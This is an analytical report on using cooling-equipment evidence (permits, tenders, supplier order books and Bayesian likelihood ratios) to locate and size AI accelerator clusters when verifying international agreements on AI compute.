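Permits are the best public record for linking equipment to a place, because the authority has to know where the equipment will stand. However, an air quality permit is likely to list the equipment that an AI site shares with ordinary data centers but not the equipment that distinguishes it. The draft permit for Google's Omaha site, for example, lists cooling towers but no CDUs. Cooling towers release droplets whose minerals become fine dust, so regulators treat them as a source of pollution, while CDUs release nothing to the outdoor air.

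Other documents can fill part of this gap. Epoch AI says that US data centers typically need building, water and air permits, and that applications often include blueprints, the number of buildings, the address and the owner. Many local governments put these documents online. When Epoch AI knows only the town or county, a permit often gives a more precise address. Epoch AI has also used a tax abatement agreement for a site that Crusoe is developing under the name Goodnight.

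A blueprint of the cooling system would be strong evidence if it showed the branches that carry coolant to each rack. But applicants can keep some plans confidential, and Epoch AI warns that publication varies between local governments and even more between countries. Permits can also go out of date when builders change their plans.

Searching permits by the owner's name may not work either. A search for Google would miss the Omaha permit, which is in another company's name. The draft permit also dates from 2025, after the first two buildings had started running, so an analyst who relied on it would have been late. Earlier documents probably existed, since builders usually need a construction permit before an operating permit.

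In a public tender, the buyer describes the work and suppliers bid for it. A buyer seeking a liquid-cooled accelerator cluster would normally have to tell bidders where to install the machines, how many there are, how to cool them and when to finish. A notice with those details would meet all four tests. It would also connect the cooling equipment to the chips, which a permit or a chiller contract doesn't do. This is an inference from what bidders need to know, with no Chinese notice to confirm it. A buyer could withhold the exact address, or order the building's cooling in a separate contract.

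Tenders could help foreign analysts most in China, because cluster owners there publish so little about their cooling. Public bodies may well have paid for some of the 42 clusters of about 10,000 accelerators that the industry ministry has counted, but Alibaba and Tencent are private companies and can buy cooling without inviting public bids. A government that wanted to hide a training run could also buy the equipment without publishing a notice. Tenders are therefore more useful for counting openly built clusters than for finding secret ones.

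### Why an order may not lead to a site

Large buyers increasingly reserve factory output before they decide where to use it. Data Center Frontier's *Schneider Electric's $2.3 Billion in AI Power and Cooling Deals Sends Message* (2025) compares these multi-year "supply capacity agreements", which guarantee the buyer a place in the queue, to the way companies reserve chips. Contract value is also a poor guide to cooling purchases. Schneider Electric's $373 million agreement with Digital Realty, announced alongside the Switch deal, covers backup power supplies, switchgear and power modules, so it would be wrong to count it as cooling for AI. According to TechInformed, the agreement includes a production line reserved for Digital Realty's switchgear.

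Orders also change after customers place them. Data Center Frontier reports that Vertiv's largest customers now order 12 to 18 months ahead, for delivery in stages. It also reports that the backlog consists of binding purchase orders, often with money paid in advance. Vertiv tells investors that customers may cancel or reschedule. The two accounts are compatible, since a customer can be bound to buy and still be free to move the delivery date. An analyst can treat such an order as good evidence that the buyer expects to need cooling within two years, but as weaker evidence of where the equipment will go.

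Some landlords install liquid cooling before any AI tenant has signed, so their orders don't necessarily indicate AI clusters. An analyst still can't ignore these orders, because landlords also build AI sites. Vertiv lists Digital Realty, Equinix, Compass and QTS as examples of colocation customers, and QTS is also the developer of the very large AI campus in Cedar Rapids.

Some liquid cooling equipment reaches the site inside other products. According to Sharecast News (2026), CoolIT's customers include NVIDIA and AMD, which design chips and sell most of them to other companies. A cold plate that CoolIT ships to either company could end up in any building that later receives the servers. CDUs can also arrive this way. Supermicro's racks at Colossus 1, the largest liquid-cooled cluster of late 2024, had a CDU in the base, so the site may not have needed a separate CDU order.

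Vertiv sells whole sections of a data center. Data Center Frontier describes Vertiv's OneCore as a complete data center in blocks of 12.5 megawatts, and its MegaMod HDX as a prefabricated unit of up to 10 megawatts and 144 racks, with liquid and air cooling included. An order for one of these might not mention CDUs, but it would include the capacity, which a list of separate parts often doesn't. Eight OneCore blocks, for example, would make a 100-megawatt site.

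Descriptions such as "liquid-cooled" can also mislead. Vertiv's EnergyCore Grid, a bank of batteries that helps data centers connect to the electricity grid, comes in liquid-cooled outdoor enclosures and can be sized to more than 200 megawatts. Data Center Frontier also describes Etica Battery, which surrounds battery cells with a non-conducting oil to prevent fires. Someone searching shipping papers for cooling terms could mistake either product for evidence of dense computing.

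Some sites with cold plates may not order CDUs for their rows of racks. Airedale, a chiller maker owned by Modine, sells a stainless steel chiller for direct liquid cooling that it says can make those CDUs unnecessary. The steel keeps the water clean enough to protect the cold plates. Vertiv's chief executive says he is "pretty sure" that CDUs will remain in use for the long term, but each company's claim favors equipment it sells. If Modine's approach spreads, the distinctive purchase at such a site would be the stainless steel chiller.

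### Cloud companies that design their own

Google released the full specification of its CDU in October 2025 through the Open Compute Project, where companies share hardware designs, according to Converge Digest's *Google Expands OCP Contributions with Project Deschutes*. In *Project Deschutes*, a presentation to the US energy research agency ARPA-E, Kabbani (2025), a Google engineer, says the company wants its own units and those of outside makers to converge on a common design. Google's unit can stand within a row of servers or away from it, works with different AI systems, and runs on water or a mixture of water and propylene glycol.

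Several manufacturers now build versions of the Project Deschutes cooling unit. Boyd (2025) exhibited a 2-megawatt unit with an approach temperature of 3 K, and nVent planned to show its own version a month later. Eaton's *What is the Open Compute Project OCP Project Deschutes?* presents the ROL4000 as an Eaton product.

Now that Google's design is public, any company can order units built to it, so an order no longer identifies Google as the buyer. But publication makes a site's cooling capacity easier to estimate, because every unit that meets the specification provides 2 megawatts of cooling under the stated conditions. An analyst who learned that a site had received 50 of them would know that it had about 100 megawatts of CDU capacity, including spares, whichever company made them.

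Amazon doesn't seem to have released a full specification for the coolant distribution unit (CDU) it designed. It presumably orders pumps, heat exchangers and assembly work rather than finished CDUs. Those parts have many industrial uses, so records of them would reveal less than an order for finished CDUs. Amazon's factory partners would know what they were assembling, so they might be the only outside companies with a clear record.

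### Who makes the equipment

More than ten companies sell CDUs internationally, including Vertiv, Schneider Electric (through Motivair), CoolIT, Boyd, Trane, nVent, Carrier, Supermicro, Rittal and LG. The number is rising fastest in China. Tom's Hardware, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that dozens of Chinese companies have announced plans to expand into liquid cooling. Envicool, one of the most prominent, supplies Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA, and its share price more than tripled in a year.

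Larger companies are buying the liquid cooling specialists. KKR, an investment firm, acquired CoolIT in 2023 and sold it to Ecolab for about $4.75 billion in a deal that closed on July 2, 2026 (Ecolab, 2026). Ecolab sells water treatment and hygiene services to customers in more than 40 industries. KKR received about 15 times the equity it had invested, according to *Kirkland Advises KKR and CoolIT on $4.75 Billion Agreement to Sell CoolIT* (2026), a note from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on the sale.

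| Company | Recent change | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CoolIT | Bought by Ecolab, July 2026 | CDUs and cold plates |
| Stellar Energy's digital business | Trane agreed to buy it, late 2025 | Prefabricated cooling plants and CDUs |
| PurgeRite | Bought by Vertiv, December 2025 | Flushing and filtering of coolant pipes |
| Boyd | Eaton now presents Boyd's Deschutes unit as its own | CDUs |

These takeovers leave fewer order books to examine, but the published accounts are no more informative. Ecolab says CoolIT's sales more than doubled in the first part of 2026. It includes them in its "Global High-Tech" business, which has annual sales of nearly $1.5 billion and also supplies ultra-pure water to chip factories. Outsiders can see that demand for liquid cooling is growing quickly, but not who is buying the equipment.

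The Chinese makers matter most for a search for undeclared clusters, because a foreign government might persuade or compel Vertiv or Ecolab to share records but would have much less influence over a Chinese company selling to a Chinese buyer. Tom's Hardware expects export controls to make some American components harder to obtain in China, which would push more Chinese orders to local firms. Envicool's trade with NVIDIA shows that a maker's nationality doesn't determine where its equipment goes.

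### The proposal to use suppliers' information

There seems to be no public case in which a cooling order alone exposed an undeclared AI cluster, though an intelligence agency might have used cooling orders this way without saying so. Epoch AI doesn't list equipment orders among the ways it finds sites for its directory. It estimates that the directory covers 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%, so other methods could still find a good deal more.

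*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that a verifier collect data center suppliers' public statements and documents they disclose privately. It proposes this because a data center needs many specialized components besides its chips, so a builder who hides the chips still has to deal with other companies. Baker and his co-authors don't single out cooling, but CDUs are an obvious component to track this way.

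Their main defenses are six "layers", such as security features in chips, network monitoring and whistleblower programs, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. They list supplier information among 15 supplementary methods that they consider either too limited to do a whole job or easy to get around. It is useful partly because evading it can expose the violator in another way. They give the example of a state that builds an underwater data center to avoid satellites. Few companies have experience with such projects, so the state may have to hire one whose staff could report it.

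That argument is weaker for cooling. A buyer who needs CDUs can choose among at least ten international makers, and soon perhaps dozens of Chinese ones. The buyer could easily avoid suppliers that cooperate with the verifier as long as one competent maker stayed outside the system. A state could also avoid needing CDUs by using air-cooled racks, as Amazon did at New Carlisle.

Complete private order books, unlike public records, would let a verifier compare the number of CDUs that makers had shipped with the number at declared sites, and ask about the difference. CoolIT advertises an output of 100 large CDUs a week, or 5,200 a year. A hidden 100-megawatt site of GB200 racks would need 68 to 168 units, or 1.3 to 3.2% of a year's output. The verifier would have to account for roughly 97 to 99% of one maker's units to distinguish the missing ones from warehouse stock, spares and resales. If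 the buyer split the order evenly among ten makers, each would supply only 7 to 17 units.

The verifier would also have to count megawatts, because units vary widely in size. Data Center Frontier reports that Carrier's CDUs go up to 5 megawatts. Sixteen of those, with no spares, could remove the 76 megawatts of heat that coolant carries away at the same site. If the paperwork gave only the number of units, an order for 16 CDUs might look like it came from a modest company.

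Order books could be more useful at sites that an owner has declared. If a company reported 5,000 GPUs in GB200 racks but had received enough CDU capacity for 50,000, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. Generous spares could explain twice the needed capacity, but hardly ten times. Baker and his co-authors propose using on-site inspections to follow up on suspicions raised by other methods, and a mismatch like this would give inspectors a specific building to start with.

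The proposal depends on suppliers knowing where their equipment ends up. Vertiv sells partly through independent representatives, channel partners and manufacturers that build its products into their own, so its sales records may show only a middleman. Its service records could be better evidence. Vertiv has about 5,000 field engineers, and since December 2025 it has owned PurgeRite, whose crews flush and filter the pipes of cooling systems. They have to visit the building to do this, no matter who ordered the equipment or how many companies handled it.

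Remote monitoring could leave similar records. Vertiv now sells software that predicts when equipment will fail, and Ecolab plans to launch a platform in November 2026 that combines CoolIT's CDUs with digital monitoring of the coolant. A supplier that received readings from the units might learn where they were and how much heat the site was releasing. Whether suppliers will hold such data depends on how they set up the service, and a secretive owner would surely refuse the connection.

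The proposal also depends on suppliers telling the truth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* addresses cases where chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies may all help their government deceive the verifier. Cooling suppliers could do the same, and altering a delivery address takes much less skill than altering a chip. The authors expect financial records to be harder to forge where whistleblower programs exist, and the same should be true of order books. They count several hundred people on the contributor lists of some leading AI models, and note that supplier staff, whom those lists probably leave out, could also report violations. A technician who flushes the cooling pipes may therefore be a better source than the order book, unless the government has assigned the work to people it trusts.

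## How far cooling evidence shifts the odds

A site has some chance of holding accelerators before an analyst learns that it has ordered liquid cooling, and the order changes that chance. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. In odds form it is the same sum the shopkeeper did with dog leads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

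If 100 of 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts are large accelerator sites, the odds that a site picked at random is one of them are 1 to 9. If 80% of the accelerator sites and 10% of the others order liquid cooling, the likelihood ratio is 8, so an order raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. Counting sites gives the same answer, since 80 accelerator sites and 90 others place orders, and 80 of 170 is 47%.

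Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites are AI training clusters, and 80 of those order liquid cooling equipment. If 30% of the other 900 sites also order it, that adds 270 sites. An order then raises the probability that a site is a training cluster from 10% to only 23%, or 80 out of 350.

These rates are illustrative round numbers. Better estimates are available, but the rates and the starting odds have to be about the same question. The 80% roughly matches the share of the largest American clusters that use liquid cooling. The 10% roughly matches the share of all other sites that use it for most of their racks. Those other sites include 100 smaller or less advanced AI sites.

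### How common accelerator sites are

*Compute at Scale* gave a best estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, including about 140 above 100 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart still use the figure of 500. Epoch AI's directory lists 96 AI sites, but the two counts hardly overlap, so their ratio of 19% is not a reliable estimate of the AI share. Epoch AI limits its directory, with some exceptions, to sites that open in 2024 or later, and it includes planned sites where construction has started.

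Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives a later count. Hyperscale companies, the largest cloud and internet firms, ran 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025, which held 48% of the world's data center capacity. If the other 52% were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 2,800 data centers in all. The other sites are mostly smaller, so the actual total is higher, but many of them fall below 10 megawatts.

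The number of AI sites needs a similar correction. Epoch AI estimates that its directory has 46% coverage, which would imply about 210 sites if the missing ones were of average size. It expects that most of the missing sites are below 100 megawatts, so the true number is probably higher. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) counts 696 sites run by "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. That count includes sites of any size, and ABI Research expects ordinary workloads to take up the larger share of these companies' capacity by 2035.

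Existing data centers may also be the wrong population to use, because new cooling equipment often goes to sites under construction. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 large data centers in the worldwide pipeline. Almost half are in the United States, where they will add about 45 gigawatts of IT power, or roughly 60 megawatts each, compared with 20 megawatts for a typical new data center in 2023. Synergy attributes much of the growth to seven companies building AI campuses, but doesn't estimate how many of the 1,500 will hold accelerators, so assuming that half will is a guess.

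| Share of sites with accelerators | Basis | After an order, 10% false positives | After an order, 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Epoch AI's 96 sites out of 2,800 | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | Illustration | 47% | 23% |
| 15% | 210 AI sites out of 1,360 hyperscale sites | 59% | 32% |
| 25% | 696 neocloud sites out of 2,800 | 73% | 47% |
| 50% | Guess for sites under construction | 89% | 73% |

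All rows assume a sensitivity of 80%. The starting share matters at least as much as the false positive rate, and analysts know less about it. For sites under construction, the last column is probably the safer guide, because some landlords now install liquid cooling in new halls even without an AI customer.

### Accelerators, size and purpose

The estimated false positive rate was based on 1,000 hypothetical sites, including 100 AI sites that don't train frontier models and 20 supercomputers. Adding 20 frontier training clusters brings the total to 1,020. Twenty is a generous number, because the record of the largest known clusters since 2022 has 13 entries and some of those have already fallen behind the frontier. If 80% of the frontier clusters use liquid cooling, 112 of the 1,020 sites use it for most of their racks: 16 frontier clusters, 55 other AI sites, 18 supercomputers and 23 ordinary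 data centers.

| Question | Before | After learning that most racks are liquid-cooled | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site hold accelerators? | 14% (140 of 1,020) | 79% (89 of 112) | 24 |
| Is it a frontier training cluster? | 2% (20 of 1,020) | 14% (16 of 112) | 8 |
| If it is an AI site, does it train frontier models? | 17% (20 of 120) | 23% (16 of 71) | 1.5 |

Finding liquid cooling in most racks makes accelerators likely, but it barely changes the odds of frontier training once the analyst knows the site is for AI. The first row counts supercomputers as accelerator sites, which most recent ones are. Its result depends heavily on the assumption that 3% of ordinary data centers use liquid in most racks. Doubling that share to 6% lowers the result from 79% to 66%. The share of other AI sites that use liquid matters less. Raising it from a third to all changes the result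 only from 74% to 85%.

An order for some liquid cooling equipment, perhaps for a single row of racks, is much weaker evidence. Of the 284 sites with any liquid cooling, 89 (31%) hold accelerators.

The ranges from the earlier estimates give a low probability that a site is a frontier training cluster, even after liquid cooling is found. Sensitivity might be 60 to 80%. If the finding is liquid cooling in most racks, the false positive rate might be 7 to 14%, and the probability is between 8 and 19%. If the finding is any liquid cooling, the false positive rate is 20 to 35%, and the probability is between 3 and 7%.

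Even the ratio of 1.5 in the last row comes from the newer chips in frontier clusters. If a training cluster and an inference site had the same GB200 racks, the ratio would be 1 and finding liquid cooling wouldn't change the odds. The ratio could fall below 1 as the other AI sites switch to liquid-only racks. If all 100 of those sites were liquid-cooled and Amazon still used air cooling in some frontier clusters, finding liquid cooling would lower the probability of frontier training from 17% to 14%.

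Whether a cluster is for training may not have a clean answer, since Pilz and Heim observed that the same clusters often both train and run models. Epoch AI has not settled the question for Google's Omaha site, but it estimates the site's IT power at 237 megawatts, based partly on the cooling plant. It also lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user, though it marks that entry "speculative".

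Size is a quantity, so a yes-or-no ratio discards most of the evidence about it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, a convenient threshold for "large". Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. If they are equally likely to be too high or too low, a site estimated at 182 megawatts has about a 10% chance of really being below 130, and one estimated at 93 megawatts has about a 10% chance of being above it. Large sites are rarer than small ones, but this shifts the figures only a little, because the sites an analyst might confuse with a 130-megawatt one draw between about 90 and 180 megawatts, not 20 megawatts like the far more numerous small sites.

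A CDU order gives a rougher estimate of IT power. Suppose a site orders 200 megawatts of CDU capacity for GB200 racks. That would serve about 80 megawatts of IT power with Vertiv's generous spares, or about 155 with CoolIT's full loading and one spare for every five units. The threshold of 130 megawatts lies between these estimates, so the analyst still wouldn't know whether the site exceeds it.

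### Comparing the indicators

The next table compares single indicators, using the same population where possible.

| Indicator | Does the site hold accelerators? | How large is it? | Does it train frontier models or only serve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any CDU order | Ratio about 3 | Little help unless the capacity is known | No help |
| CDUs for most racks | Ratio about 24 | IT power within a factor of about two | Ratio of 1.5 or less |
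| Capacity of the outdoor plant | Ratio about 2 above 100 MW | IT power usually within a factor of 1.4 | Only by ruling out small sites |
| Cooling capacity per square meter of building | Probably useful, but unmeasured | No help alone | No help |
| Total power | Ratio about 2 above 100 MW, much higher above 500 MW | Direct answer | Only by ruling out small sites |

The ratio of 2 for total power is rough. About a quarter of the data centers above 10 megawatts in *Compute at Scale* exceeded 100 megawatts. The sites in Epoch AI's directory average 157 megawatts, but a few very large sites raise that average, so perhaps half exceed 100 megawatts, twice the share in *Compute at Scale*.

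Cryptocurrency mines are one reason the ratio isn't higher. American mines average 75 megawatts, and the largest, at 500, would rank among the biggest AI sites in the world. SatVu (2025) calls the Rockdale bitcoin mine a "data centre", and its thermal image of the site shows cooling systems and substations like those an analyst would look for at an AI campus. Because no American mine exceeds 500 megawatts, power above that level is strong evidence of AI, but only four of the 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's directory have that much IT power.

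Utility records might reveal a site's total power use even if nobody has seen the site. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for high consumption that changes little between day and night. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also draw steady power, so an analyst working from electricity records alone has to consider a much wider population than the 1,020 sites above, and a ratio of 2 would be too high for it.

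Cooling capacity per square meter looks promising because the difference between AI training halls and ordinary ones is large and may be growing. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) puts the power of next-generation AI racks at up to 130 kilowatts, nearly 19 times the 2021 level. Analysts have sorted buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus by cooling capacity, but nobody has published an error rate for doing so.

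The measure also depends on which area the analyst uses. Koopmanschap and Barten's example of a suspicious site has 10 megawatts on 2,000 square meters, or 5 kilowatts per square meter. Pilz and Heim's typical new site has 20 megawatts and their average campus covers 10,000 square meters, which gives 2 kilowatts per square meter. They warn that a published area may refer to the whole campus, the building or only the space for equipment. If the building covered 40% of that campus, the ordinary site would have 5 kilowatts per square meter of building and look just as suspicious. Analysts who measure roofs in satellite images can avoid this error, but they must still count the floors.

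### Why cooling and power count only once

A site's cooling capacity and its power measure almost the same thing, which is why Epoch AI can calculate one from the other. An analyst therefore can't treat them as separate signs of AI.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the indicators are independent within each group, so that among accelerator sites, for example, the large ones are no more likely than the small ones to use liquid. Otherwise the correct formula is

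combined ratio = ratio of the first indicator × ratio of the second among sites that already show the first

In the example of 1,000 sites, a liquid cooling order has a likelihood ratio of 8. If 50 of the 100 accelerator sites and 225 of the 900 others draw more than 100 megawatts, that level of power use has a ratio of 2. If the same sites also have more than 100 megawatts of outdoor cooling, that has a ratio of 2 as well. Multiplying the three ratios gives 32, for a probability of 78%.

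Outdoor cooling adds no information once the analyst knows the site's power, because every site with one has the other. Removing it leaves a likelihood ratio of 16 and a probability of 64%. That is still too high if, among the 900 other sites, large ones are more likely to order liquid cooling. This is plausible because the companies with the largest campuses can most easily afford a liquid-cooled hall. Suppose that 60 of the 90 other sites with orders draw more than 100 megawatts, as do 50 of the 80 accelerator sites with orders. A site with an order and that much power then has a 50 in 110, or 45%, probability of being an accelerator site. The order alone gave 47%, so learning that the site was large did not raise the probability.

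The numbers in this example are invented, but power and cooling are linked. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that power, cooling and water are no longer separate design choices for AI sites, because electrical density determines how much heat the racks produce, and the heat determines how the owner cools them. The strength of the link among ordinary data centers is unknown, so an analyst would need a survey that recorded both power and cooling at each site to combine these indicators properly.

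Several measurements of the same heat are still useful for estimating size, as they were at Abilene. The overlap between them also matters less when the question is whether a building is a data center at all. A smelter can draw 100 megawatts without rows of chillers, so finding both power and chillers is better evidence of a data center than finding power alone.

Evidence unrelated to cooling adds more than further cooling evidence does. Koopmanschap and Barten expect independent methods to raise the chance of detection when used together. They cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Mistakes in sales records have little to do with how much heat a building releases. Scher and Thiergart include whistleblowers, leaks and interviews among their methods. The owner's account can also help show what a data center is used for. *Verifying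 International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Inspectors might reasonably doubt that claim, but cooling data would not give them a reason to.

### When liquid cooling is missing

The likelihood ratio for not finding an indicator is the share of true cases without it divided by the share of other cases without it. In the first illustration, 20% of accelerator sites and 90% of the others have no liquid cooling, so the ratio is 0.22 and the probability that a site is an accelerator site falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the false positive rate is 30%, the probability falls to 3.1% instead. These figures assume somebody has looked inside the building.

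How far cooling evidence shifts the odds depends heavily on which chips the owner might have. The table keeps the starting probability and the false positive rate at 10% each.

| If accelerator sites used | Sensitivity | Probability after finding no liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, GB300 or Vera Rubin racks | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| The mix at the largest American clusters | 80% | 2.4% |
| H100s | 25–65% | 4–8% |
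| Trainium2 | Near 0% | 11% |

An inspector who finds no liquid cooling can rule out GB200 racks but learns almost nothing about Trainium2. At an Amazon site, the absence of liquid cooling slightly raises the probability of Trainium2, because liquid cooling there would suggest some other kind of site.

Owners don't always choose liquid cooling, even for chips that run better on it. Meta, for example, has air-cooled H100 clusters. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models cooling choices for AI sites based on how each option performs in each climate, but acknowledges that firms also consider familiarity, supplier relationships, and what their staff and existing equipment can handle.

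A probability of 2.4% can also mislead an analyst who applies it to many sites. In the first illustration, 830 of the 1,000 sites have no liquid cooling, and 20 of those 830 hold accelerators. Dropping all 830 from a search would miss a fifth of the accelerator sites. A search for AI sites in the United States that dropped sites without liquid cooling would miss New Carlisle, the largest by power.

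Most analysts can't look inside a site, and finding no public record of an order is much weaker evidence than finding no equipment. Suppose one order in ten leaves a public record, whoever places it. Among the 1,000 sites, 8 accelerator sites and 9 others then have a record. Finding a record still has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability that a site is an accelerator site from 10% to 47%. But 92 accelerator sites and 891 others have no record, so finding none lowers the probability only to 9.4%. An owner hiding a cluster also has reason to avoid all of these signs, so a missing sign is even weaker evidence.
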